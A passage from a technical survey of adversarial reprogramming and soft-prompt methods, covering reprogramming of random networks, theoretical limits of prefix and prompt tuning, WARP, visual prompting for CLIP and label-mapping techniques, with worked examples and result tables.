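In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues trained digit-reading programs for untrained copies of their six image networks. Five of the copies read between 10% and 45% of the digits correctly, where guessing gives 10%. The 50-layer ResNet reached 93.3%, less than 2 points below its trained version. They concluded that the network's original task is important for reprogramming, but the comparison shows only that training made a difference, not whether the choice of task did. They also suggested a simpler explanation, that random weights may be badly scaled, which would make a good program hard to find even if one exists.

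Neekhara and colleagues repeated the test on text classifiers. The table gives percentage accuracy with random weights, then with trained weights in brackets. For the random networks, the "original task" determines only the vocabulary and the set of labels.

| Original task | New task | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Surnames, 5 languages | 44.3 (97.0) | 63.1 (99.7) | 93.1 (99.2) |
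| Questions | Arabic tweets | 50.0 (87.5) | 70.0 (83.5) | 76.3 (87.3) |
| Surnames, 18 languages | Questions | 28.2 (95.2) | 80.0 (97.2) | 33.5 (97.6) |
| Surnames, 18 languages | Arabic tweets | 51.5 (84.8) | 69.3 (84.3) | 60.0 (86.5) |
| Film reviews | Arabic tweets | 50.5 (88.3) | 84.0 (86.8) | 84.3 (87.0) |

Training helped in all 15 cases, but by very different amounts. The untrained LSTMs did no better than guessing on the tweets. Two of the untrained film-review networks came within 2.75 percentage points of their trained versions, or 11 tweets in a test set of 400.

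These results also weaken the team's comparison with a one-layer classifier, which scored 71.5% on surnames. The untrained convolutional network scored 93.1%, so a program can beat that classifier even when the network has no learned features.

### Why the default settings mattered

Englert and Lazić suspected that the earlier image experiments had used random networks in a poor state. Many image networks, including all those they tested, contain *batch normalisation* layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network in a workable range. Such a layer replaces each incoming value $u$ with

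$$\hat u = \frac{u-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the values arriving at that point and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. During training, the layer computes both from the current batch of pictures and keeps running averages. Once training is over, it uses the recorded averages.

An untrained network has no recorded averages, so the software supplies a default mean of 0 and a default variance of 1. Subtracting 0 and dividing by 1 changes nothing, so the network behaves as if it had no batch normalisation layers. If each of 50 layers then makes a typical signal 20% smaller, the output signal is about 70,000 times weaker than the input. Gradients shrink in the same way as they travel back through the layers, which leaves very little to train a program with. Layers that enlarge the signal cause the opposite problem.

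Englert and Lazić fixed the problem by passing 50 images of random pixels through each network once while each batch normalisation layer recorded the mean and variance of its input. They then froze everything, so the networks still had random weights and had never processed a real picture.

They trained programs on MNIST with two arrangements. The first used the 2018 frame, with the digit about a tenth of the input's width, close to the 2018 proportion. The second enlarged the digit to fill the input and blended it with the program, giving the digit a weight of only 4.6% in the best overall setting. The table compares the percentage accuracies for both arrangements, each averaged over five random networks, with the 2018 results.

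| Network | Trained, 2018 | Untrained, 2018 | Untrained, framed, 2022 | Untrained, blended, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5 | 45.4 | 77.3 | 90.2 |
| Inception V4 | 96.5 | 18.6 | – | – |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 97.4 | 11.4 | – | – |
| ResNet V2, 152 layers | 95.3 | 10.3 | 33.6 | 72.0 |
| ResNet V2, 101 layers | 96.6 | 17.6 | 78.3 | 90.9 |
| ResNet V2, 50 layers | 95.0 | 93.3 | 77.1 | 88.8 |
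| ResNet, 50 layers | – | – | 67.2 | 91.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | – | – | 88.5 | 91.8 |

Random networks can clearly be made to read digits, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from batch normalisation. Englert and Lazić also changed how the digit and program were combined, and they reported no runs with batch normalisation's default averages. In the framed arrangement, accuracy improved greatly on three of the four networks that both teams tested, but fell from 93.3% to 77.1% on the 50-layer ResNet V2. Elsayed and colleagues had trained their program for that network on about 12 million pictures, ten times as many as Englert and Lazić used, which may explain the drop. The default averages also can't explain the poor results on text, since standard LSTMs have no batch normalisation.

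Where the averages were low, individual runs often either worked well or failed completely. With larger digits inside the frame, EfficientNet averaged 51.5% with a standard deviation of 45 points. Each run used new random weights, so either the weights or the training could have caused the failures.

The same blend gave 70% to 77% accuracy on small pictures of clothing and 43% to 76% on handwritten Japanese characters. Englert and Lazić did not try photographs such as CIFAR-10, so their results show that a simple task doesn't need learned features, but not whether a harder one does.

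### A program that silences unhelpful neurons

Englert and Lazić also proved that, under certain conditions, random networks can be reprogrammed almost perfectly. Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of $k$ neurons and a single output:

$$N(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j \max(0,\, w_j\cdot x).$$

Each neuron applies ReLU to a weighted sum of the $d$ inputs, and the sign of $a_j$ determines whether the result is added to the output or subtracted from it. The sign of the output gives the predicted class.

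The new task has two classes, represented by opposite corners of a $d$-dimensional cube, $\phi$ and $-\phi$. Each example is a copy of its class's corner in which the sign of each coordinate is flipped with probability $1/2-\tau$. A small $\tau$ makes the task hard because the examples are nearly random. This is a crude model of MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white.

A neuron is helpful if $a_j(w_j\cdot\phi)$ is positive. It then responds mainly to one class and pushes the output towards that class. If the product is negative, the neuron responds to one class but pushes the output towards the other. In a random network, about half the neurons are of each kind. The program $p$, which the attacker adds to every input, solves the equations

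$$w_j\cdot p = 0 \ \text{ for helpful neurons}, \qquad w_j\cdot p = -c \ \text{ for unhelpful ones},$$

where $c$ is a positive number, $\sqrt{d}$ divided by the square root of the number of unhelpful neurons. The helpful neurons work as before. The unhelpful ones have $c$ subtracted from their sums, so they contribute less and often nothing.

A network with three neurons shows the effect:

$$N(x)=\max(0,x_1)-\max(0,2x_2)-\max(0,-x_3).$$

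Let the positive class be (1, 1, 1) and the negative class (−1, −1, −1). The first input scores 1 − 2 − 0 = −1 and the second 0 − 0 − 1 = −1, so the network classifies both as negative. The middle neuron is unhelpful because it responds to the positive class and lowers the score. Adding the program (0, −1, 0) changes the inputs to (1, 0, 1) and (−1, −2, −1), which score 1 and −1, so the network now classifies both correctly.

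If the network has no more neurons than inputs, there are at least as many unknowns as equations, and the random weight vectors are almost certainly independent, so the equations have a solution. The theorem therefore assumes $k\le d$. It also assumes Gaussian first-layer weights, second-layer weights of equal size and random sign, and limits on how fast the task's difficulty and the size of its inputs grow with $d$. A wider network can handle harder tasks but only smaller inputs. Under these assumptions, the expected accuracy approaches 100% as $d$ grows.

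The theorem shows that a good program exists, but it doesn't show that gradient training would find it. The attacker has to know $\phi$ to write the program down, and anyone who knows $\phi$ can already classify an example by checking the sign of $\phi\cdot x$. The construction helps explain how a fixed addition to the input can select among a network's neurons, but it isn't a practical attack.

### How long training can make reprogramming fail

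Training can also remove the variety that a program needs. Englert and Lazić studied the same kind of network, without the limit on width, trained on *orthogonally separable* data. In such data, any two examples from the same class have a positive inner product, and any two from opposite classes have an inner product of zero or less.

They proved that if training continues forever, every neuron that doesn't fade to nothing relative to the rest ends up pointing in one of two directions, $v_+$ or $v_-$. Each is the direction of the shortest vector whose inner product with every example of one class is at least 1. With $v_+$ and $v_-$ now standing for those two shortest vectors, the sign of the network's output depends only on

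$$\max(0,\, v_+\cdot x)-\max(0,\, v_-\cdot x).$$

However many neurons the network has, it now computes a function that two could compute. Suppose a program adds no more to $v_+\cdot x$ than to $v_-\cdot x$. The network can then answer "positive" only if $(v_+-v_-)\cdot x$ was already above zero before the program was added. If the new task's positive examples mostly lie on the other side, the network gets nearly all of them wrong. A program that favours $v_+$ instead causes the same trouble for the negative examples. One class always suffers, and the accuracy of any program is at most

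$$\frac12+\frac12 e^{-2d\tau^2\cos^2\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between $\phi$ and $v_+-v_-$, and must be more than 90 degrees. For 784 inputs, $\tau=0.1$ and an angle of 120 degrees, the limit is 51%.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Training must use infinitely small steps, run for an infinite time, and minimize an exponential or logistic loss. At the start, each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights must match in size, and for each class, at least one neuron must respond to an example of that class and push the output toward that class.

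The limit also depends on the direction of the new task. For a corner $\phi$ chosen at random, $\cos^2\alpha$ averages $1/d$, which cancels the $d$ in the exponent. With a value that small, the limit is never below 80%, so the theorem rules out good reprogramming only for tasks whose direction is markedly opposed to that of the original task. An attacker who sees the new task before choosing the output mapping could also swap the two labels, which would bring the angle below 90 degrees, where the theorem does not apply.

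Englert and Lazić left this prediction for future experiments to test. The prediction fits the failure of the networks trained on Chinese digits, whose training data was also simple, but those networks are deeper and have ten output labels.

### Reachable labels and their relabelling

Both theorems concern one kind of small network. In their 2026 theory, Ye and colleagues instead treat the frozen model $f$ as any function that returns a single label, and study what surrounds it.

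Take $m$ examples of the new task, $x_1$ to $x_m$. Each input transformation $h_{\text{in}}$ makes the model return a list of $m$ labels,

$$\big(f(h_{\text{in}}(x_1)),\dots,f(h_{\text{in}}(x_m))\big).$$

A list of the model's labels for $m$ examples is *reachable* if some allowed input transformation produces it. The output mapping $h_{\text{out}}$ then turns each label in the list into an answer. Let $\Pi_R(m)$ be the largest number of lists reachable on any $m$ examples, and $\Pi_H(m)$ the largest number of patterns of answers that the allowed output mappings can make from one reachable list. The attacker can produce at most $\Pi_R(m)\times\Pi_H(m)$ patterns of answers on $m$ examples.

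If the available programs can produce 8 different lists of labels for ten pictures, and the available tables can relabel each list in 4 ways, the attacker can produce at most 32 of the 1,024 possible patterns of yes-or-no answers. The fewer patterns the attacker can produce, the less likely it is that one fits the training examples by luck and fails on new ones.

The theory then divides the error. Let $R^*$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on the new task, $R_{\text{MR}}$ the lowest that any allowed program and table could achieve, and $R$ the error rate of the pair that training actually found. Then

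$$R-R^* = \underbrace{(R-R_{\text{MR}})}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{MR}}-R^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

More examples reduce the estimation error. With $n$ training examples, it is at most

$$\eta+4\sqrt6\,\sqrt{\frac{\log\Pi_R(2n)+\log\Pi_H(2n)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\eta$ is how far training stopped short of the best fit to the examples. The two logarithms add, so a more flexible program and a more flexible table each increase the number of examples needed. For a specially constructed two-answer problem, Ye and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid this cost, apart from a constant factor.

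The formula is very loose as a numerical guarantee. For programs added to the input, the theory's estimate of $\log\Pi_R$ grows with the number of values in the program. The 2018 digit programs had about 266,000 values and were trained on 60,000 pictures, so even the formula for the simplest models puts the limit far above 100%. Yet those programs did almost as well on test digits as on training digits.

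### Five disease grades from two labels

No number of examples reduces the approximation error. Ye and colleagues show that it equals

$$\inf_{h_{\text{in}}}\Big\{\big(R_{\text{all}}(h_{\text{in}})-R^*\big)+\big(R_H(h_{\text{in}})-R_{\text{all}}(h_{\text{in}})\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $R_{\text{all}}(h_{\text{in}})$ is the lowest error rate for a given input transformation with any table, and $R_H(h_{\text{in}})$ is the lowest with the tables the attacker allows. The first difference is the error caused by information missing from the model's labels, and the second is the error caused by restricting the table. The infimum is the smallest value that the allowed input transformations can reach or approach.

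Suppose a service returns only "safe" or "unsafe", and an attacker wants it to sort retinal photographs into five grades of disease. The attacker can map "safe" to one grade and "unsafe" to another. The other three grades are never returned, so every photograph with one of those grades is misclassified, whatever adversarial program the attacker uses. If the grades are equally common, the best possible accuracy is 40%.

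In general, the limit is the combined share of the two most common grades. If the shares are 70%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%, accuracy could reach 80%, which might look good even though the system would never report three of the five grades.

An attacker who gets more information back from the model can avoid this limit. Probabilities can distinguish more answers than there are labels, as in the experiment that sorted Wikipedia abstracts into 14 topics using three probabilities. An attacker who receives only labels could submit each photograph three times, with a different program each time, since three answers with two possible labels each give eight combinations. Whether there are programs that separate the grades would then depend on the model.

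### Experiments with synthetic data and rotated digits

Ye and colleagues checked the theory on a synthetic task with 16 possible inputs in eight pairs. In one version, the program could swap the members of some pairs and the table was fixed. In another, the program did nothing and the table could reverse the answers for the same pairs. Both versions had exactly the same estimation error, but this was guaranteed because they allowed the same set of classifiers and used the same rule to choose one. With eight training examples, the error was 4.8 percentage points when two pairs could change and 17.7 when all eight could. It disappeared by 512 examples.

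Splitting the approximation error is useful because two different faults can produce the same overall error rate. In another comparison, merging the labels of each pair produced a 50% error rate, and so did keeping the labels separate but forcing the table to give a wrong answer for one member of each pair. Fixing the first fault requires a better program, while fixing the second requires a better table.

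The team then froze networks trained on upright MNIST digits and used them to judge whether digits turned by 90 degrees were odd or even. The networks returned only a digit from 0 to 9. The team either left the input unchanged or chose one of four rotations for it. To turn the output into "odd" or "even", they used either a single cut-off, such as "5 or more is odd", or any of the 1,024 ways to label the ten digits. The table gives percentage error with 3,200 training examples for a fully connected network and a small convolutional one.

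| Input transformation | Output mapping | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cut-off | 43.9 | 39.6 |
| None | Any table | 39.8 | 35.4 |
| Four rotations | Cut-off | 36.1 | 33.5 |
| Four rotations | Any table | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Four rotations, untrained network | Any table | 43.6 | 50.8 |

When both parts were flexible enough, 50 examples were sufficient to find the right rotation and reach the same low error. When either part was restricted, extra examples helped a little and then stopped helping.

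The untrained networks in the last row did little or no better than guessing, but this does not contradict Englert and Lazić. Ye and colleagues allowed only four rotations, whereas a learned program can set about 150,000 pixel values in an image 224 pixels wide. Turning a digit upright helps only a network that can already recognize digits. The experiment also used only one untrained network of each design.

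### Does it matter how similar the two tasks are?

An earlier theory ties success more closely to the original task. In *Voice2Series* (2021), Yang, Tsai and Chen reprogrammed speech models to classify other kinds of time series, and proved an upper limit on the expected error. It has the form

$$\text{error on the new task}\ \le\ \text{error on the original task}+C\,W,$$

where $C$ is a positive constant. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between two sets of internal representations, one from the original task's inputs and one from the new task's inputs with the program added. It measures how far, on average, one set would have to move to match the other. A good original model and a program that brings the two sets close together therefore guarantee a low error.

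This need not contradict the finding of Zheng and colleagues that similarity between tasks does not help. They measured how well the new inputs matched the desired labels before adding a program, while $W$ compares representations after adding it. A program might move the representations of shuffled digits into the range that photographs produce, even though shuffled digits look nothing like photographs.

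Under this limit, a small $W$ guarantees success if the original model is good, but a large $W$ does not imply failure. Ye and colleagues make the same point about their own upper limit, which includes a comparable distance alongside the original model's error. Their limit has a third term for relabelled answers that are wrong for the new task, since inputs can resemble the original data overall and still get the wrong labels. In their exact formula, the result depends on whether the model's labels separate the new task's classes, not on whether the inputs resemble the training data.

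The *Voice2Series* limit does not explain why reprogramming works on random networks. An untrained classifier is about as accurate as guessing on its nominal original task, so the limit's first term is already large and the limit guarantees almost nothing. Englert and Lazić nevertheless reprogrammed most of their random networks to classify digits with about 90% accuracy.

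## Learned prompts that adapt language and image models

*WARP* (Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May, 2021), short for Word-level Adversarial ReProgramming, turned the 2018 attack into a way of adapting language models. The paper reprints the earlier picture of a handwritten digit inside its learned border. It is not obvious why the right border lets an ImageNet classifier read digits, but *WARP* points out that reprogramming has a more natural explanation in language models. People can rephrase many tasks as text with a gap in it, and a model that predicts missing words does the task by filling the gap.

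### A border made of word vectors

For most of its experiments, the WARP team froze RoBERTa, a *masked language model*, which learns by predicting words hidden in ordinary text. RoBERTa's word embeddings have 1,024 numbers each. WARP places a few extra embeddings around the text, along with a mask token that marks a gap, and trains their numbers directly. The learned embeddings form a *soft prompt*, because they don't have to match any real word.

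This avoids the difficulty Neekhara and colleagues had with choosing words, because the finished program never has to be converted into words. As in the 2018 experiments, the original input is surrounded by added material but not altered.

WARP also trains the output mapping, which consists of one embedding for each answer. Let $T_p(x)$ be the text $x$ with the prompt embeddings $p$ and the mask inserted, $f(T_p(x))$ the vector that RoBERTa computes at the mask, and $v_y$ the embedding for answer $y$. The probability of that answer is

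$$\Pr(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(v_y\cdot f(T_p(x))\big)}{\sum_{i}\exp\big(v_i\cdot f(T_p(x))\big)}.$$

Training adjusts $p$ and the answer embeddings to minimize $-\log \Pr(y\mid x)$ over the labelled examples.

Suppose the task is to judge whether the sentence "A warm and funny film" is positive or negative. One layout in the paper puts one learned embedding before the sentence and three after it. If the vector at the mask has a dot product of 2.0 with the "positive" embedding and 0.5 with the "negative" one, the probability of "positive" is $e^{2.0}/(e^{2.0}+e^{0.5})$, or 82%. The four prompt embeddings and two answer embeddings together contain 6,144 numbers, while RoBERTa has 355 million weights.

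### What the learned embeddings added

In 2021, WARP scored 81.6 on the public leaderboard of GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, with fewer than 25,000 trained values per task. It scored higher than every other entry with fewer than 25 million trained values, but lower than fully fine-tuned RoBERTa, which scored 88.1.

The leaderboard comparison favored WARP because many of the smaller entries started from weaker models. One of them used adapters, small trainable layers inserted into a frozen network, and scored 80.2 with BERT, an older model than RoBERTa. All results in the table use RoBERTa and GLUE's development data. SST-2 is the GLUE task of judging sentences from film reviews, and the average covers eight tasks.

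| Method | Trained values | SST-2 accuracy (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on frozen features | up to 3,072 | 88.4 | 71.0 |
| WARP, no prompt embeddings | up to 3,072 | 89.8 | 72.4 |
| WARP, 1 prompt embedding | up to 4,096 | 93.8 | 78.8 |
| WARP, 8 prompt embeddings | under 11,000 | 95.4 | 82.1 |
| WARP, 20 prompt embeddings | under 25,000 | 96.0 | 84.8 |
| Adapters | 3 million | 96.3 | 88.3 |
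| Full fine-tuning | 355 million | 96.4 | 88.9 |

With no prompt embeddings, WARP trains only the answer embeddings, so this row shows the effect of the output mapping without the program. Adding twenty prompt embeddings raised the average by more than 12 points. Starting three of the tasks from a program already trained on a larger, related task raised the average to 86.4, which is still below the average for adapters.

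AutoPrompt (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) searches the vocabulary for real words to add to the text. Its best version reached 91.2% on SST-2 with three or six words, while WARP reached 93.8% with a single embedding. With a few hundred training examples or fewer, the two methods did about equally well.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tried WARP with only 32 training examples per task, using a smaller model called ALBERT. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, WARP scored 69.1%. GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger 2020 model, scored 69.0% with examples in its prompt and no further training. GPT-3 led on that task's development data, 72.9% to 71.8%, while WARP had a clearer lead on a second task, 82.4% to 75.6%. To get WARP's results, the team started training from prompts that humans had written and combined the votes of 20 separately trained programs.

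To find out what the programs had learned, the team looked up the real words closest to each trained embedding. None of the prompt embeddings was near a word that made sense for its task. Some answer embeddings were easier to interpret. The one for negative reviews was close to "defective", and the one for positive reviews to "important".

### Prefix tuning and prompt tuning

At about the same time, Li and Liang (2021) developed a similar method in *Prefix-Tuning* for models that write text. One of their tasks was to turn a table entry such as "name: Starbucks, type: coffee shop" into the sentence "Starbucks serves coffee." Written instructions to summarize a table did not work on their two models, GPT-2 and BART, so they trained vectors to replace the instructions.

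Their prefix supplies learned vectors at every layer of the network, whereas WARP adds them only at the input. If $h_i$ stands for everything the network computes at position $i$, then

$$h_i=\begin{cases}P_\theta[i] & \text{if } i \text{ is in the prefix,}\\ \mathrm{LM}(z_i,h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the table of learned vectors, $z_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $\mathrm{LM}$ is the frozen language model, which uses all earlier positions. Training $P_\theta$ directly was unstable, so Li and Liang used a large auxiliary network to generate it from a smaller table. After training, they kept only $P_\theta$. The method needs no output mapping because the model's output text is already the answer.

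A prefix with about 0.1% as many values as the model matched fine-tuning at describing tables. At summarizing news, it scored 35.05 on a measure of overlap with human-written summaries, while fine-tuning scored 37.25.

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) simplified the approach. Its method, *prompt tuning*, adds learned vectors only to the embedded input, as WARP does, but needs no trained output layer for each task. The paper tested T5 language models of different sizes to see how size affected the results.

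Of these methods, only WARP clearly descends from adversarial reprogramming. Li and Liang say they were inspired by prompting, in particular GPT-3's ability to follow instructions and examples. WARP describes prefix tuning as parallel work, and the survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) credits Li and Liang with developing soft prompts independently. Lester and colleagues compare their method with prefix tuning and adapters, which places it in the same tradition of adapting language models by training few parameters. This fits the view of Ye and colleagues that reprogramming and prompting often developed in parallel, in separate research communities. Both lines of work arrived at nearly the same optimisation problem.

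### Why a prefix cannot redirect attention within a layer

All these language models are *transformers*, whose central component is the attention layer. In such a layer, the token at position $i$ gives every position $j$ a positive score $e_{ij}$, which the layer turns into a weight:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e_{ij}}{\sum_r e_{ir}}.$$

The layer computes a vector $u_j$ from each token, and its output $t_i$ is the weighted average of these vectors. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what a learned vector placed before the text can change in this calculation.

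Each $e_{ij}$ depends only on two tokens and the frozen weights, so the scores between words of the text stay the same. The learned vector only adds a term to the denominator. If it takes a share $\alpha_i$ of the attention, then

$$A'_{ij}=(1-\alpha_i)A_{ij},\qquad t'_i=\alpha_i u_0+(1-\alpha_i)t_i,$$

where $u_0$ is the vector that the layer computes from the prefix. Suppose a token gives three words 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention. A prefix that takes half leaves them with 30%, 15% and 5%. The first word still gets twice as much as the second, and no prefix of any kind could reverse their order within that layer. Fine-tuning could, because it changes the weights that produce the scores.

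The prefix can therefore only pull the layer's output towards a fixed vector. Elsayed and colleagues found a similar limit for linear models, in which a program adds the same amount to every score, but here the strength of the pull, $\alpha_i$, varies with the text. The strict limit applies only within one layer, because the altered output can change how attention is distributed in the next.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers. They trained a one-layer model to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but with a one-vector prefix instead, its accuracy was 0%. The prefix could not change the model's learned pattern of attending to the smallest digits first.

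They then trained a one-layer model on a mix of four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to every digit, and adding two. When nothing indicated which task they wanted, the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A suitable prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%.

In a deeper model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix of 12 vectors made the model sort and then add one, a combination that was not in its training, with 93% accuracy. Another prefix, trained to make the model replace each digit with the number of times it occurred, reached only 1%. LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, reached 92% on this counting task with the same number of trained values, so the prefix did not fail because it had too few.

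Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prompt can bring out or combine skills a model already has but may not be able to add new ones. They note that they used toy models and that how far these limits apply to large models is unknown.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) challenges the idea that fixed attention explains prefix tuning's weak results. In its experiments on large language models, prefixes changed the attention patterns considerably but still performed badly. Both findings can be true, since a prefix takes attention away from the text in every layer and can rearrange it in later ones. The paper suggests instead that a short prefix performs badly because it gets too little of the attention when the input is long.

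### Universal in principle, limited in a given model

Other proofs seem to support the opposite conclusion. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) showed that a single attention head, the basic unit of an attention layer, can approximate any continuous function if it has the right frozen weights and prefix. *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* treats the prompt as a program and the frozen transformer as its interpreter, and proves that such a transformer can chain simple subprograms into longer ones. Elsayed and colleagues predicted something similar for recurrent networks.

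These results concern what some transformer could do, and the earlier paper by Petrov and colleagues shows how special the weights can be. In one construction, the learned vector contains a complete table of answers, and the frozen network only looks them up. The network never needs to change its attention, so the construction does not conflict with the sorting experiment. But anyone who could write that table would already have the answers and would not need the model.

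Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) wanted results that hold for any transformer. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, they proved that the number of question-and-answer pairs a prompt can reliably make a model reproduce grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. This number also has a ceiling that depends on the model, however long the prompt is. They point out that one published universality construction would need a prompt of more than $10^{10^{640}}$ numbers to store two short pairs. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gives an example of two training pairs that no prompt of any length can make a one-layer transformer fit exactly.

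Prompts made of real words are more restricted than soft prompts because there are far fewer of them. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows only about $3\times10^{23}$ five-word prompts, while 100 yes-or-no questions can be answered in $2^{100}$, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$, ways. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and question, five-word prompts can produce at most one in four million of the possible sets of answers.

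Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved general limits of this kind. They also showed that deciding whether a good enough prompt of moderate length exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem efficiently, but a search can still find useful prompts, as AutoPrompt's did.

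In their theory, a prompt much shorter than the task usually makes little difference, while one much longer tends to make the model copy the same answer from the prompt for every question that has the same length and last token. They recommend keeping the prompt's length in proportion to that of the answers.

### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain some of these limits by treating the prompt as evidence. They trained small networks to predict coin flips, using a new coin with a random bias for each sequence. The ideal predictor starts with no opinion about the coin. After $n$ flips with $h$ heads, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

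$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

Suppose someone wants the network to predict flips of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After a prefix of six made-up flips, the ideal prediction for heads is 2/8, or 25%, if the prefix contains one head, and 1/8, or 12.5%, if it contains none. No sequence of six flips gives exactly 20%, and the network keeps revising its estimate as new flips arrive. A soft prompt of six learned vectors did better than any of the 64 possible sequences and made the predictions optimal.

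The second target was a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal chances of each. The ideal predictor assigns probability to only these two biases and settles on one after a few flips. No prefix of coin flips can put the network into that state, because a prefix of mostly tails suggests a coin biased towards tails and a balanced prefix suggests a fair coin. Fine-tuning all the weights achieved the best possible predictions, while soft prompts helped somewhat but fell short even with 25 vectors.

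A soft prompt isn't a sequence of real coin flips, so this theory doesn't strictly cover it. Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts also worked on a transformer with random weights. With them, its predictions were close to optimal for both the two-coin task and coins of random bias, but the transformer's accuracy fell quickly after 50 flips, the length used to train the prompt. Soft prompts had little effect on an untrained LSTM. As in the image experiments of Englert and Lazić, a suitable input could make a random network perform a task, but the network's design mattered.

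### Visual prompts for a model that reads labels

For image models, the counterpart of a soft prompt is a learned pattern of pixels. Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues applied this method, called visual prompting, to CLIP in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (2022). They trained one pattern for each task and laid it over every image.

CLIP has two parts, an image encoder $\phi_I$ and a text encoder $\phi_T$, which turn pictures and phrases into vectors of the same length. Its developers trained it to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To classify a picture $x$, the user writes a phrase $a_c$ for each class $c$, and the model scores it as

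$$s_c=\tau\cos\big(\phi_I(x+\delta),\ \phi_T(a_c)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the learned pattern and $\tau$ a fixed scale. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

The text encoder removes the need for an arbitrary table of labels, such as one in which "goldfish" stands for rivers. To sort satellite photographs, a user writes "a photo of a river" and "a photo of a forest", and the model returns a score for each description.

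Zhang and colleagues measured how much a learned pattern adds when the user has CLIP's gradients and 16 training pictures per class. Average accuracy over ten datasets rose from 57.2% without a pattern to 74.4% with one. Three datasets account for three quarters of that gain:

| New task | CLIP alone (%) | With a learned pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 17.9 | 60.2 |
| Traffic signs | 21.0 | 65.1 |
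| Satellite photographs | 47.9 | 90.9 |
| Flowers | 71.3 | 86.8 |
| Pets | 89.1 | 90.7 |
| Car models | 65.2 | 66.2 |
| Food | 85.9 | 81.6 |

The phrases already specify the task, and CLIP can attempt it without any pattern, so on pets or cars the pattern only adjusts an ability the model already has. On food, the pattern made the model worse. Reading house numbers is closer to reprogramming in the 2018 sense, because CLIP alone did little better than random guessing among ten digits.

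### Tables that change during training

Ordinary image classifiers have no text encoder, so they still need an output mapping. Tsai and colleagues used frequency mapping, which fixes the output mapping before training. But the program changes which labels the network returns, so the mapping can go out of date. *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2023) introduced *iterative label mapping*, which recomputes the one-to-one mapping as training proceeds.

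A table that matches each answer to a single label ignores most of the original labels. *Bayesian-Guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming* (2024), by Cai, Ye and colleagues, instead gives every pair of label and answer a weight, based on how often the two go together in the training data. If a network returns "lakeside" for 40 training pictures, of which 30 show rivers and 10 show lakes, that label counts 0.75 towards "river" and 0.25 towards "lake". Another label, "seashore", might count 0.1 towards "river" and 0.9 towards "lake".

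If a new picture scores 0.6 for "lakeside" and 0.4 for "seashore", the totals are

$$\text{river}: 0.6(0.75)+0.4(0.1)=0.49,\qquad \text{lake}: 0.6(0.25)+0.4(0.9)=0.51.$$

The answer is "lake", although the top label alone would suggest a river. A variant called BLM+ estimates the weights from the probabilities of several top labels instead of only the first.

### How much training the pattern still needs

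YORO, from the 2026 paper *You Only Reprogram Once*, is the method with which Li and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 pictures without training a program. It assumes that the network's scores $z$ for pictures of class $c$ scatter around an average $\mu_c$, and that the scatter, described by a matrix $\Sigma$, is the same for every class. If $\pi_c$ is the share of training pictures in class $c$, the best choice is the class with the highest

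$$g_c(z)=z^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c-\tfrac12\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\pi_c.$$

Suppose two equally common classes have average scores of (4, 1) and (1, 3) on two labels, and $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. If we leave out the equal $\log\pi_c$ terms, a picture that scores (3, 2) gets $14-8.5=5.5$ for the first class and $9-5=4$ for the second, so the method picks the first. It computes all the averages and $\Sigma$ in one pass through the training pictures, without gradients. With 1,000 labels, $\Sigma$ is hard to estimate from few pictures, so the method blends it with a multiple of the identity matrix.

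The table compares percentage accuracies on ResNet-18. Every method lays a pattern over full-size images. The first three methods trained the pattern for 200 passes through the data. In the "Trained layer" column, a linear output layer was trained together with the pattern, also for 200 passes. YORO left the pattern untrained, and the last column shows its accuracy after at most 20 passes of added training. The average covers 12 datasets.

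| New task | Iterative | Bayesian | BLM+ | Trained layer | YORO | YORO, then training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 23.2 | 39.2 | 44.1 | 82.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Car models | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 38.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.8 | 41.2 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Traffic signs | 76.8 | 82.1 | 82.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 | 84.5 |
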